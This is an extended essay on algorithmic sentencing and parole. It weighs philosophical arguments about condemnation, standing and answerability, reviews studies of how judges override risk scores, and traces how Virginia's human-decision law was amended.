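Standing is the right to make a particular criticism. A mother can reproach her son for forgetting her birthday, but a stranger can't, even if the stranger is right that he should have phoned. A judge can condemn a burglar on behalf of the public because the public's institutions gave her that job. Software can classify something without condemning anyone, as a spam filter does when it puts a message in the junk folder.

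Some philosophers reject premise 1 because they think the conviction itself condemns the offender. If they are right, a machine could choose the sentence once a jury had convicted. The Turner case poses a problem for this view because people thought the judge's choice of sentence belittled the crime, even though the jury had already convicted Turner.

How much the conclusion matters depends on what justifies prison. *Punishing to Send a Message* (Ryu and Sewell, 2025) defends the theory that punishment is justified because it expresses a fitting message. On that theory, imprisonment without a message is unjustified. Someone who thinks prison is justified by the crimes it prevents might regret the loss of condemnation but accept it in exchange for better sentences.

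### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

To test this argument, the philosopher Isaac Taylor (2023) describes two imaginary judges in *Justice by Algorithm*. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and decides the sentence herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR, which uses data about each defendant to recommend a sentence. Joe is free to ignore the recommendation, but he always follows it and never uses his own judgement. ProTRACTOR's recommendations are exactly as good as Judy's sentences, so any objection to Joe has to be about something other than bad results.

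Taylor says that condemnation is lost without human judgement. When Judy gives a robber eight years because he terrorised an old man, the length of the sentence expresses her view of how wrong the robbery was. Joe may also give him eight years, but he hasn't judged this robbery to be worse than last week's, so his sentence can't express that judgement.

Taylor relies on a distinction between two kinds of responsibility. A person is accountable for a result if others can properly praise or blame them for it. An action is attributable to a person if it reflects their values and judgement, so that it makes sense to ask them to defend it. If Joe knew that ProTRACTOR was unreliable, he would be to blame for the unjust sentences that followed. But if ProTRACTOR had a racial bias that nobody could have detected, its biased sentences would not reflect Joe's values. Joe can explain why he trusts the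 program, but he has no answer of his own if a defendant asks why the sentence is eight years.

One objection is that Joe can read out the same words as Judy. He can tell the robber that his crime was cruel and deserves eight years, and the robber, the victim and the public will all hear a condemnation. Nobody in the courtroom can see that Judy thought about the number of years and Joe didn't. Real judges also don't feel indignant about every shoplifter they sentence, and they may pity some.

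Taylor can answer the point about feelings, since he requires only that the judgement be Joe's own. The point about identical words is harder to answer, but a real case suggests that the wording is not all that matters. In 2004 Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, admitted that a machine had signed his letters of condolence to the families of dead soldiers. Some of the families were insulted, though a real signature would not have changed the wording, and Rumsfeld promised to sign each letter himself.

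A stronger objection is that Joe, who sat through the trial, may sincerely believe that the robbery was vile. He lacks only a view about why this robber should get eight years when another got six, and many real judges have no very definite view about that either. The difference between Judy and Joe is therefore smaller than it first appears, although Judy can at least say what made this robbery worse than the last one.

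### Who has to be in control

Taylor does not conclude that courts should ban algorithms. He considers three principles, each of which says that somebody must have "meaningful control" over sentencing decisions, but they differ about who:

- **Judges.** The judge would have to understand why the program recommended eight years and agree. Taylor thinks this would preserve condemnation but may be unattainable, because the program may be too complex or too secret to understand, and judges may defer to it anyway.
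- **Any human being.** This version comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where some people argue that designers can exercise control long before anyone uses the weapon. Taylor finds it too weak. A victim of robbery needs to know that her community takes her rights seriously, and a software company's engineers can't assure her of that.
- **Public agents.** These are people whose actions count as the community's because the community effectively directs them. They could be judges, or officials at a public agency that designs a sentencing program.

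Taylor defends the last of these, which he calls "meaningful public control". He argues that designers can condemn an offender by writing a program that predictably gives longer sentences for some crimes than for others, as long as they act on the public's behalf and onlookers can understand the result.

The principle would still exclude some programs that learn their own weights from old cases. The designers of such a program may be unable to say why it treats one robbery as worse than another, in which case its sentences aren't attributable to them either. A private company could build a program for the state, but Taylor thinks the company would need strict specifications, since its commercial interests may differ from the public's values. He doubts it would be enough for the program to reflect values that most citizens share, because citizens might then owe compensation for its mistakes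 without its sentences being their decisions.

The state would also have to keep control of the program after adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them Yet* reports a warning from Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, about "model drift", in which a model developed to match its designers' values may change in ways they would find deeply troubling.

### Condemning in advance

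Mandatory sentences show that the person who pronounces a sentence need not have chosen it. In England and Wales, a judge must give every adult murderer a life sentence, even if she thinks it too harsh. The murderer is still condemned, because Parliament condemned murder in advance and the judge conveys that condemnation. A legislature could try to condemn offenders in the same way through an algorithm it adopts.

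Legislators can condemn a crime through a sentencing rule if they understand what the rule expresses. Everyone who votes for "life for murder" knows what it means, and the same would be true of a published scheme that added two years for attacking a witness. But suppose legislators adopt a program trained on old cases, and it gives six years to a man who attacked a witness and four to a man who threw a single punch, for reasons nobody has worked out. The legislators have approved a method of producing sentences, but neither they nor the judge has decided that the first attack was worse, so nobody has told the first man that it was.

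Condemnation fixed in advance is also crude. The law in *Woodson* condemned the lookout as severely as the gunman. Under English law, the judge sets a murderer's minimum term and uses it to distinguish a mercy killing from a contract killing.

Another challenge to premise 2 is that groups such as courts condemn people without having a single mind. For example, three appeal judges might have to decide whether a robbery was aggravated, which requires both that the robber planned it and that the victim was vulnerable.

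| | Planned? | Vulnerable victim? | Aggravated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each question separately, the court will rule that the robbery was aggravated, although only Judge A thinks so. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager called this the doctrinal paradox. A company can also take a moral position without having a mind. In 2012 BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter over the deaths of 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig.

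So condemnation doesn't require any one person to hold the whole view. But each of the three judges considered the robbery and can defend her votes, and people at BP decided that the company should admit guilt. These examples don't rule out software contributing to a group's decision, but they also don't show that a group could condemn anyone if none of its members had judged the crime.

### When the state itself lacks standing

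Taylor discusses an argument by the philosopher Tommie Shelby that also counts against human judges. Shelby thinks a state may lack the standing to condemn crimes in which it is complicit or that resemble its own wrongs. He suspects the United States is in this position, and suggests that its authorities should use punishment only to contain violent crime, without claiming the moral high ground.

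If Shelby is right, an American judge is a hypocrite when she condemns a drug dealer from a neighbourhood the state has neglected, and the condemnation argument gives no reason to prefer her to a machine. Taylor replies that public control would still be valuable because it would make the system's contradictions more visible than leaving hard decisions to opaque programs or unaccountable companies would. This is a reason for openness, and a published program might be as open as a judge.

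### Trading places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case for human judges on democratic equality. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be subject to the same kind of decision themselves. Their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of drunk driving enforces a rule that also applies to her, and next year their places could be reversed. They think this makes the verdict a form of self-government and gives the act of judging a sense of "there but for the grace of God".

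In their later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez add that role reversal makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that AI lacks a judge's ability to empathise with people, including "their failings and their follies".

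The argument combines a legal claim, that judges are subject to the rules they apply, with a psychological claim, that this makes them more sympathetic. The legal claim is true of most judges, but being subject to the rules doesn't guarantee sympathy. Mark Ciavarella, a Pennsylvania judge, was liable to the criminal law, yet he sent large numbers of children to juvenile detention for minor offences while taking money from people behind a private detention centre. In 2011 another judge sentenced him to 28 years in prison.

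For many judges, the reversal is also only formal. A 60-year-old judge who has never been poor or in trouble with the police is very unlikely to end up in the position of the 20-year-old lookout threatened by an older cousin. Judges may sympathise most with defendants who resemble them. Persky had also been a student athlete at Stanford, and critics of the Turner sentence suspected that he saw himself in the defendant. California's judicial conduct commission found no clear evidence of bias. A jury drawn from the whole community probably spreads its sympathy more evenly, but American juries seldom choose prison sentences.

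In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that human judges should be subject to their own decisions but doubts that AI judges need to be. He argues that this role reversal serves further ends that AI judges might achieve in other ways. One such end could be preventing favouritism. A king who is immune from the law can make it as harsh as he likes without suffering under it, but a program without interests gains nothing from such immunity.

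Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that equality is more than a safeguard, and that citizens can object to being ruled by something that is not subject to the law, even if it is impartial. But the legislators who adopt a program are subject to the law and could be sentenced by the program themselves. If they, rather than the program, decide sentences through rules they understand, then roles can be reversed. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument would then exclude much the same software as Taylor's.

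### An AI system with attitudes of its own

Taylor treats ProTRACTOR as a tool without values. An AI system that could sincerely judge a robbery to be cruel might itself seem able to condemn the robber.

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that AI judges can't have the right kind of reasons. He imagines a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write, using only patterns in earlier texts. It rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the monster can truthfully cite only patterns of words, which give him no reason to pay. We could describe the monster as if it had beliefs, but that wouldn't show that it has any, since we could describe a thermostat the same way.

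By stipulation, the monster in the example only follows correlations. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks the same is true of AI judges "barring outrageous assumptions", but a critic can dispute this, because a human judge may have reasons even though a complete account of her neurons would describe only causes.

Even if a future system had attitudes, it would still need standing to condemn. A French judge could read Turner's file and sincerely conclude that he deserved six years, but she couldn't condemn him on behalf of California. Forrest says AI "is of us, but not actually us". But a community can give an outsider standing, as Hong Kong does when it appoints foreign judges to its highest court, where Sumption sat until 2024. A legislature might claim to appoint a machine in the same way.

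Sumption could be criticised for his rulings, however, and prosecuted if he took a bribe. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask whether blame should extend to AI systems. If people could properly blame a system for an unjust sentence, it would be much closer to a judge who can answer for her decisions, and to the robot defendant that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson imagine. Even if the system had attitudes, the community would still have to authorise it to speak on the community's behalf and have some way of holding it responsible.

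### Officials who can be questioned, appealed against and removed

According to the argument from answerability, when the state locks someone up, there should be a named official whom people can question about the decision, whose decision they can appeal, and whom they can remove from office. This argument does not depend on what a sentence expresses.

Of these powers, the right of appeal depends least on a human decision-maker. A defendant needs someone else who has the power to change the result, and human judges could hear appeals against a machine's decisions. The Nation (2026) argues that nobody can challenge a proprietary system's reasoning on appeal, but publishing the system would at least partly meet that objection.

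Questioning a judge also has limits. She has to explain her sentence in court, but the defendant can't cross-examine her about it afterwards, and American judges are immune from lawsuits over their rulings. Her answer is still valuable because it can be her own. She can defend an eight-year sentence or admit that she was wrong, while Joe can only refer the question to the program's designers.

The power to remove a decision-maker seems most clearly to require that the decision-maker be a person, though the state can withdraw a bad program more easily than it can dismiss a bad judge. Federal judges normally serve for life, and between 1789 and 2025 Congress removed only eight, none for an unjust sentence. State judges are often easier to remove. In 2018 California voters recalled Judge Aaron Persky because of the sentence he gave Brock Turner. He lost his job for a decision that was recognisably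 his, which can't happen to a program.

But the threat of removal also affects other defendants. Sanford Gordon and Sidak Yntiso found that sentences in six California counties became markedly harsher once the campaign against Persky began. Those offenders had done nothing to deserve the increase. Having to answer to voters can therefore make a judge less fair to a defendant.

### Refusing parole

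Taylor counts parole hearings among the sentencing decisions his principle covers, but his argument fits them less well. A judge who gives a robber eight years condemns the robbery, whereas a parole board that later refuses to release him because he is dangerous usually makes no new judgement about how wrong the robbery was. Louisiana's low-risk rule barred Calvin Alexander from parole, and applying it required no harsher judgement of his drug offences. Barring him may have been unjust, but not because the state had failed to condemn him properly.

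Blame still matters under some parole laws. The Nebraska statute in *Greenholtz* let the board refuse parole if release would "depreciate the seriousness" of the crime, and New York's board applies a similar test. A board that refuses parole on this ground is saying that the prisoner's crime was too grave for him to leave yet. Because this condemns him, the argument applies to the refusal as it does to a sentence.

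Answerability gives a better reason to keep a person involved when parole is refused only because of risk. Alexander could reasonably ask who decided that he should stay in prison. Prison officials could say that the law left them no choice, the makers of the risk tool that they only supplied a forecast, and legislators that they passed a general rule and had never heard of him. All of them could be telling the truth, and nobody would have answered for keeping a blind 70-year-old in prison. By contrast, when Louisiana's board refuses parole after a hearing, particular members have voted against the prisoner, and reporters can count how often each of them does so.

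Legislators answer to voters for the low-risk rule, but Louisiana doesn't let people vote while they are in prison for a felony. Its law also gives prisoners no right to appeal a refusal of parole. A human board there answers mainly to the governor who appoints it and to the public, and much less to the people it keeps in prison.

The public also tends to demand answers about releases but not about refusals, and it is hard to think of a parole official who has lost their job for keeping a harmless person in prison. In January 2018 the Parole Board for England and Wales announced that it would release John Worboys, a taxi driver convicted of attacks on 12 women. Two victims challenged the decision, and the High Court overturned it because the panel had not looked closely enough at evidence of other attacks. The board's chair, Nick Hardwick, resigned under pressure from the justice secretary,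 although he had not sat on the panel. The case led to a procedure that also lets prisoners ask for some refusals to be reconsidered.

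## What judges and boards do with a score in front of them

Most courts and parole boards that use a risk score leave the decision to a person, who can depart from the tool's recommendation. Researchers call this an override. Supporters hope the tool will provide an accurate forecast while the judge can still hear the defendant, give reasons and answer for the sentence.

Giving judges a score but leaving the decision to them fails if they accept the score without checking it, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe, who always follows the program, is the extreme case. The arrangement also fails if judges override the score for poor reasons, because the defendant then loses the accurate forecast and gets nothing worthwhile in return.

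### Good and bad overrides

A judge can have good reasons to depart from a score. She may discover that the tool counted a burglary someone else committed, or know something it doesn't record, such as that a prisoner is nearly blind. She may also accept the forecast and still think the crime deserves a shorter sentence than the score suggests.

A bad override can look much like a good one from outside. The simple tool described earlier gives a 25-year-old with four arrests a 39 per cent chance of reoffending. A judge who raises that to 60 per cent because of his four arrests has counted them twice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge sees things the tool doesn't take into account, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, but also things that predict little or nothing, such as a defendant's manner in court. If her only aim is a better forecast, she improves on the tool only when she can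 tell which of these things help predict reoffending.

Researchers can't work out how well a judge will decide with a score by testing the judge and the tool separately, so they have to test the two together. An accurate tool makes no difference if judges ignore it, and a judge who knew when to distrust a mediocre tool could still benefit from it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The most rigorous test took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of how a risk tool affects judges' decisions. The judge received the recommendation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before deciding on bail in a randomly chosen subset of the 1,891 cases, and decided without it in the rest. The judge could release a defendant on a signed promise to return, or require a small or large cash payment.

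Judges who saw the recommendation made the decision it proposed about 70 per cent of the time. That sounds like a lot of deference, but two forecasters can agree often without either influencing the other. Suppose a tool recommends cash bail for 20 defendants in 100. A judge who has never seen its recommendations also requires cash from 20, and picks them by drawing names from a hat. On average, their decisions will overlap like this:

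| | Judge requires no cash | Judge requires cash |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends no cash | 64 | 16 |
| Tool recommends cash | 16 | 4 |

A judge who ignores the tool could still agree with it in 68 cases out of 100. A 70 per cent agreement rate could therefore come from judges who usually follow the tool or from judges who pay it no attention.

Judges who saw the PSA's recommendation and judges who didn't showed no significant difference in how often they were too strict with people who would not have reoffended, or too lenient with people who would. The result was the same for men and women and across racial groups.

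The judges may still have used the tool. It could have made them stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, with little effect on the total number of errors. The trial could also have missed a small effect. If the cases were split about evenly and about 30 per cent of defendants in each half reoffended, a difference of three or four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also found that following the PSA every time would have produced more errors than the judges made unaided, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have reoffended. The Dane County judges were therefore probably right more often than not in the 30 per cent of cases where they departed from the tool, at least by this measure. But the PSA uses only nine facts about a defendant, so the result is weak evidence of how judges would compare with a much better forecaster.

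### Few signs of blind acceptance

Other research gives little support to the fear that people will do whatever a score suggests. In a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants forecast whether defendants would reoffend and then saw an algorithm's advice. They changed their forecasts in only 7 per cent of cases. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's sentencing tool influenced judges less over time. If judges had come to rely on it, its influence should have grown. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that existing studies do not suggest over-reliance, and that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

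Older studies reported better results from risk tools. In 2019 Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 studies of places that had adopted one, and estimated that adoption multiplied the odds of imprisonment by 0.63 and the odds of reoffending by 0.85. If half of all defendants would have gone to prison without the tool, 39 per cent would go with it. If 30 per cent would have reoffended, 27 per cent would do so. Those would be worthwhile gains, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the researchers rated the evidence as weak. A county that adopts a risk tool may also be hiring more probation officers or trying to empty its jail, and people comparing results before and after can mistake the effects of those changes for effects of the tool. The Wisconsin trial avoided this problem and found no such gains.

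A judge who resists a score may still not be exercising much judgement. In a 1975 study, Ebbesen and Konečni found that judges who claimed to weigh a wide range of facts when setting bail seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment on bail decisions, Dhami and Ayton found that a rule using only two facts best described the decisions of three-quarters of participants. Dhami later found a similar pattern in the records of two British courts. These results are old, and other courts may behave differently. Still, they show that judges can approve someone else's recommendation without much thought even when no algorithm is involved, so removing the score would not necessarily make them think harder.

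### Overrides in Virginia

Judges in Virginia have often overridden the sentencing tool the state introduced in 2003. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that following the tool every time would have reduced imprisonment, so on balance the overrides seem to have kept people in prison whom the legislature had hoped to punish in other ways.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race helped predict departures from the tool's sentencing advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants received longer ones.

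Judges depart from risk scores for different reasons. A judge who gives a 20-year-old less time than his score suggests may agree with the forecast but think his youth makes him less to blame, which the tool was never meant to consider. This looks like the kind of judgement that defenders of human sentencing want to keep, though it will probably make the public somewhat less safe. If researchers count every such sentence as a forecasting error, they will make judges look worse at forecasting than they are.

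Judges have no such defence for giving black defendants longer sentences. Some of the gap could come from facts about the crimes missing from the researchers' data, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it may reflect bias against people outside the judge's own group. If they are right, the power to override the tool let judges bring back a bias that its recommendations had left out.

### Which judges' overrides help

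Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that a minority of their 62 bail judges did better than the algorithm, and they also looked into how. The court assigned cases at random, so differences between judges' results could not simply come from one judge getting easier defendants. The researchers collected facts from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, including whether the defendant was homeless or lived out of state, whether there were aggravating circumstances, and what a pretrial officer had recommended. When they added these facts to a model trained to copy the judges' decisions, it copied the better judges more closely but the weaker judges less closely. The better judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or who faced charges of violence against an adult. The weaker judges distrusted defendants with an out-of-state address. This seems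 sensible, since such a defendant may go home and not come back, but the address predicted little. A weak judge may therefore have a respectable reason for an override. The study is fairly small, and its explanation of what the better judges do is only suggestive, but it shows why there may be no single answer for a whole court to whether overrides improve decisions.

Suppose a court has ten judges, each of whom overrides the tool 100 times a year. Two of them each correct ten more forecasts than they make wrong. The other eight each make five more wrong than they correct. The court ends up with 20 more wrong forecasts a year than if it had always followed the tool, even though two of its judges are better than the tool.

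A chief judge who knew these figures could stop the eight from overriding the algorithm. The forecasts would improve, but defendants before those judges would be arguing to someone who couldn't act on what they said, while defendants in other courtrooms still could persuade their judge. It would be better to show the eight what they are getting wrong and see whether they improve. Accuracy is also a better measure of overrides in bail than in sentencing, where a judge may depart from the forecast because of what the crime deserves.

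Laypeople also lose accuracy, on average, when they override an algorithm. In Green and Chen (2019), participants who saw an algorithm's forecasts predicted reoffending more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm itself. The forecasts also reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, though their effect on high-risk defendants differed by race.

### Parole boards and one-way overrides

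The Virginia, Wisconsin and Angelova studies concern sentencing or bail, and parole boards may respond to scores differently. Several members often decide a case together, and they know the public will blame them much more for a released prisoner's next crime than for refusing parole needlessly. They may therefore override low scores more readily than high ones.

The law can strengthen or weaken that tendency. Louisiana's low-risk rule lets board members override a low score to keep a man in prison, but they must refuse a man with a higher score even if they all believe he is safe. An earlier panel was able to override a higher score to let Alonzo Allen out. Hawaii's rule pushes the other way by favouring the release of low-risk applicants, and it doesn't force the board to refuse someone all its members believe is safe.

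### Lord Sales's warning

The evidence that judges resist scores comes mostly from simple tools with obvious limits. Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, is worried about better tools. In November 2026 he told a conference at the law firm DAC Beachcroft that the more reliable an AI system becomes, the more inclined people will be to accept its answers. The human supervisor may gradually come to approve them without real scrutiny.

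Suppose a judge needs half an hour to check a recommendation properly and always spots a mistake. If one recommendation in five is wrong, she finds a mistake for every two and a half hours of checking, on average. If one in a hundred is wrong, she finds one every 50 hours. Most people would then check less carefully, and a court short of judges would probably encourage them to, even though checking matters just as much to a defendant whose recommendation is wrong.

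Sales also thinks that judges who stop checking will forget how. Quoted in Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026), he said that wrong answers from AI are a smaller danger in the long run than people losing the ability to recognise them. Young lawyers develop judgement by reading dozens of cases, drafting notes that someone senior criticises, and making bad arguments. If AI does that work, the next generation of judges will have had less practice. Hilborne (2026), in *Sales*, reports that he called it unsustainable to require a human check while eliminating the training people need to do it. He suggested that some lawyers should do parts of their training without AI, and that law firms, and perhaps the judiciary, may have to invest much more in a smaller group of experts.

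Sales was predicting how AI would affect legal work in general, and offered no measurements. In sentencing, his argument applies more strongly to systems that recommend sentences than to tools that predict risk. Judges have never been especially good at forecasting reoffending, and they rarely learn whether they were right, so a risk tool takes away little skill they would otherwise keep. But a judge who has spent ten years approving recommended sentences may have lost her sense of why one robbery deserves four years and another six. She could still read out a sentence and sign the order, but she would struggle to explain what was wrong with a recommendation.

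He suggested that AI might make the first decision in planning, welfare or regulatory cases, with review by a human court. But he said that more serious criminal proceedings were "plainly a very different matter".

### Making someone responsible for the check

According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), a position statement by the judges of England and Wales requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. AI must not determine the outcome of a case, and the judge remains fully accountable.

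Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued the statement. In 2023 he had become the first judge known to have used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He explained that he had given it a task he was about to do himself, that he already knew the answer, and that he could recognise an acceptable one. A judge needs that kind of knowledge to verify an output, and she doesn't have it when she reads that a man has a 40 per cent chance of reoffending. She can check that his convictions are correct and ask whether the tool has missed something important, but only a study of many released prisoners can show whether 40 per cent is about right. She can't do that with one man's file, so she can't comply with a rule that requires her to verify the score.

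Ben Green, who ran the 2019 experiment with Chen, argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools and shift blame to front-line staff. In court, a government that could not defend letting a secret formula choose who goes to prison could say that the formula only advises and that a judge checks it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reasoned partly along these lines when it allowed judges to continue using COMPAS. But if judges cannot detect the tool's errors, the promise of a check reassures the public without protecting defendants.

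The judge also becomes the obvious person to blame, whether she follows a bad score or overrides a good one. The officials who bought the tool and the company that built it can point out that the decision was hers.

Abolishing the rule would solve only part of this problem. Even a hurried judge may notice that the file includes a burglary committed by another man, and without her the mistake would affect the sentence. It can also be fair to hold her responsible. The argument from answerability is that a person must answer for the decision, and she agreed to be that person when she took the job. Green's objection is strongest against a rule that holds her responsible for errors she cannot find.

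A fairer rule would make the judge answer for the facts of the case and the sentence, and require the agency that bought the tool to show that its scores are calibrated and its error rates are tolerable. The English position statement goes some way towards this by making a central steering group responsible for overseeing how courts develop, test and use AI tools. The risk is that the judge and the agency will each assume the other has done the checking.

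### Arrangements that might preserve judgement

Researchers know little about which working arrangements help judges use a score well. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say courts still need to learn when the tools lead to real improvements. Most of the proposals below therefore rest on reasoning and evidence from related experiments.

One proposal is for judges to decide before they see the score. Experiments have repeatedly found that judges are prone to anchoring, where the first number they hear pulls their own estimate towards it, and to confirmation bias, where they look for facts that support what they already believe. Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, raises a similar concern in a lecture reported in The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*. She says judges must be free of hidden influences that shape their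 answer before they have reasoned their way to it, and she fears a gradual drift from standardised risk scores to standardised decisions.

The judge could record a provisional sentence of five years, open the score, and then record her final sentence. If the final sentence were six years, the defendant would know that the score had added a year and could demand a reason for it. Eric Loomis had no such evidence of how the score affected his sentence. The court would have to keep the score out of the presentence report, because the judge reads the report before she would record the provisional sentence.

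Judges who decide before seeing the score may make little use of it, because people tend to stick with a decision once they have made it. Participants in Grgić-Hlača's study made their own forecasts first and hardly ever changed them after seeing the algorithm's. If judges behaved the same way, deciding first would protect their independence but lose most of the benefit of an accurate tool. A state that cares mainly about accuracy might reasonably prefer to show them the score at the start.

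Written reasons might also help, depending on when the state requires them. Colorado's parole board has to record its reasons when it departs from the guidelines. This discourages careless overrides, but it also makes it easier to follow the recommendation than to depart from it. Requiring reasons whether the board follows or departs would remove that difference. It would do little good if the board could just write "high risk score", so its reasons for following a score should include what the prisoner argued against it and why that argument failed. Even then, reasons would let a defendant challenge a decision but wouldn't guarantee that it rests on anything predictive. The weaker judges in Angelova's study, for example, could have cited an out-of-state address.

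None of this works without enough time for each case. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who headed civil justice in England and Wales as Master of the Rolls, warned in August 2026 that it would become hard to tell an AI that assists a judge from one that decides. In a speech covered in Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026), he said that if a judge has 1,000 decisions in front of her, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval of the machine's recommendations". In a 40-hour week, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be long enough to notice that a file belongs to someone else, but it is too short to hear a prisoner explain what has changed since his last hearing.

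A court could save time by reviewing only the cases that defendants dispute. This would suit an articulate man with a lawyer, but Calvin Alexander, who can't read or write, might never have asked for a review. If a state wants human judgement in every decision to imprison, it has to pay for enough judges or board members, which will use up some of the savings that make the software attractive.

Courts could also publish how often each judge overrides the tool. A judge who never overrides it in a thousand cases is probably not checking it much, unless the tool is extraordinarily good. But a high rate doesn't prove careful judgement. Manchanda and colleagues found that Houston's magistrates often disagreed about similar defendants, so two judges with the same override rate might be overriding the tool in opposite kinds of case. Courts would need to report whether each override made the decision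 harsher or more lenient, what reason the judge gave, and what happened afterwards.

If a parole board published its results, they would reveal its lenient mistakes but not most of its harsh ones, because only released prisoners can reoffend where anyone will see it. That could make board members even more cautious. To balance this, the board could also publish how many low-risk prisoners it refused to release and how many extra years they served as a result.

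A more direct way to test reviewers is to give them mistakes to find. Airports project images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether the staff are paying attention. A parole board could do something similar in training by mixing a few invented files into a batch of real ones and adding a burglary committed by someone else to some of the invented files. If its members approve the scores anyway, the board will know they aren't reading the files.

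## What the law requires of the human decision-maker

A parole board whose members approve scores without reading the files may still be obeying the law, depending on the wording of the human-decision requirement, the rule that a human must make the decision. There are four kinds of human-decision requirement, and some laws combine several of them.

- A machine must not decide alone. European Union law restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing".
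- A human must take part. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* (2025), nobody may decide a sentence or a parole case "without the involvement of a human decision-maker".
- A particular official must decide. The Virginia statute gives each decision to "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision".
- The person affected may object. In Virginia, any use of a tool's prediction is "subject to any challenge or objection permitted by law".

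A court clerk who forwards a computer-generated sentence to the prison has taken part in the decision, but she isn't the judge. If the judge signs the same sentence without reading it, the right official has acted, but the number of years still comes entirely from the program.

### How Virginia's wording changed

Virginia's law began as a much stricter bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1642* (2025), which Delegate Cliff Hayes introduced in January 2025. The bill would have required a "qualified human decision maker" to review and approve a tool's output before anyone used it in a decision about bail, sentencing, probation or parole. The record would have had to include the output and the reasons for accepting, changing or rejecting it. Unlike Colorado's rule for its parole board, the bill as introduced would have required an explanation whether or not the official followed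 the tool.

That requirement lasted two weeks. A House committee's version of *House Bill No. 1642* required only that a tool's output not be "the sole basis" for a decision and that a human make the final one. It also left sentencing off the list of decisions it covered. In February a Senate committee's version put sentencing back and replaced "a human" with the official legally in charge of the decision. It barred decisions made "solely on the basis of a recommendation or prediction" from a tool and let people challenge the tool as well as its output. The Virginia General Assembly passed this version.

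Governor Glenn Youngkin sent the bill back with two changes. He replaced the ban on relying solely on a tool with the wording about "the involvement of a human decision-maker", and he removed the tool itself from the list of things a person could challenge. According to BillSponsor's *Virginia House Bill 1642* (2025), both chambers accepted the changes unanimously on 2 April, and the law took effect on 1 July.

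The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Governor's Amendments and Vetoes* (2025), a summary for legislators, called the words about a human decision-maker "clarifying language". The National Court Reporters Association, which had lobbied the governor's office, welcomed the result in *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). Hayes's first draft defined "human oversight", but the phrase doesn't appear in the enacted text.

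### What the change permits

Suppose a judge reads only a program's recommendation of a three-year sentence and signs the order. The bill the legislature first passed would have forbidden this because the recommendation was the sole basis for the sentence, but the wording that replaced the ban doesn't forbid it, because a human was involved.

Youngkin left the preceding sentence unchanged, so the judge must still make the decision. A judge who signs an order without reading it arguably hasn't made one, and if Virginia's courts read the statute that way, the change matters much less. They might not, because lawyers routinely say that a judge made an order she merely signed, and a court would notice that the legislature had passed an express ban on relying solely on a tool and then gave it up.

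It is unclear what the involvement clause adds, since a judge who makes a decision is already involved in it. One possible explanation is that Virginia's general definitions count companies and government agencies as "persons", so the "other person charged" with a decision could be an agency that has automated it. The clause would then require some human being in the agency to take part.

The enacted wording also covers one arrangement that a ban on sole reliance would not. Suppose prison software automatically refuses parole to anyone who has both a moderate risk score and a recent disciplinary offence. The score is not the sole basis for the refusal, but no human is involved.

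Neither version stops a judge from lengthening a sentence because of a forecast if she also has another reason. Ryan McDougle, the Republican leader in the state senate, worried about this. *How should Virginia courtrooms handle artificial intelligence?*, Pope's radio report from before the governor acted, quotes him comparing the danger to the film *Minority Report*, in which people suffer for what a system predicts rather than for what they did. Hayes told Pope that his bill would prevent decisions "without human intervention", which describes the governor's wording better than the bill as it then stood.

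The right to object is weaker than it looks, because "permitted by law" limits defendants to the challenges they already had. Virginia includes its risk tool in its sentencing guidelines, and state law already bars appeals over a judge's failure to follow the guidelines. Dropping the word "tool" may matter less, because a lawyer who objects to a prediction can probably still argue that nobody has tested the tool on Virginians.

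Even people who look up the law may misunderstand it. BillSponsor's summary describes the abandoned "sole basis" rule. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services told members that the governor's amendments removed the right to challenge a tool's use, but didn't mention that the right to challenge the tool's recommendations and predictions remains.

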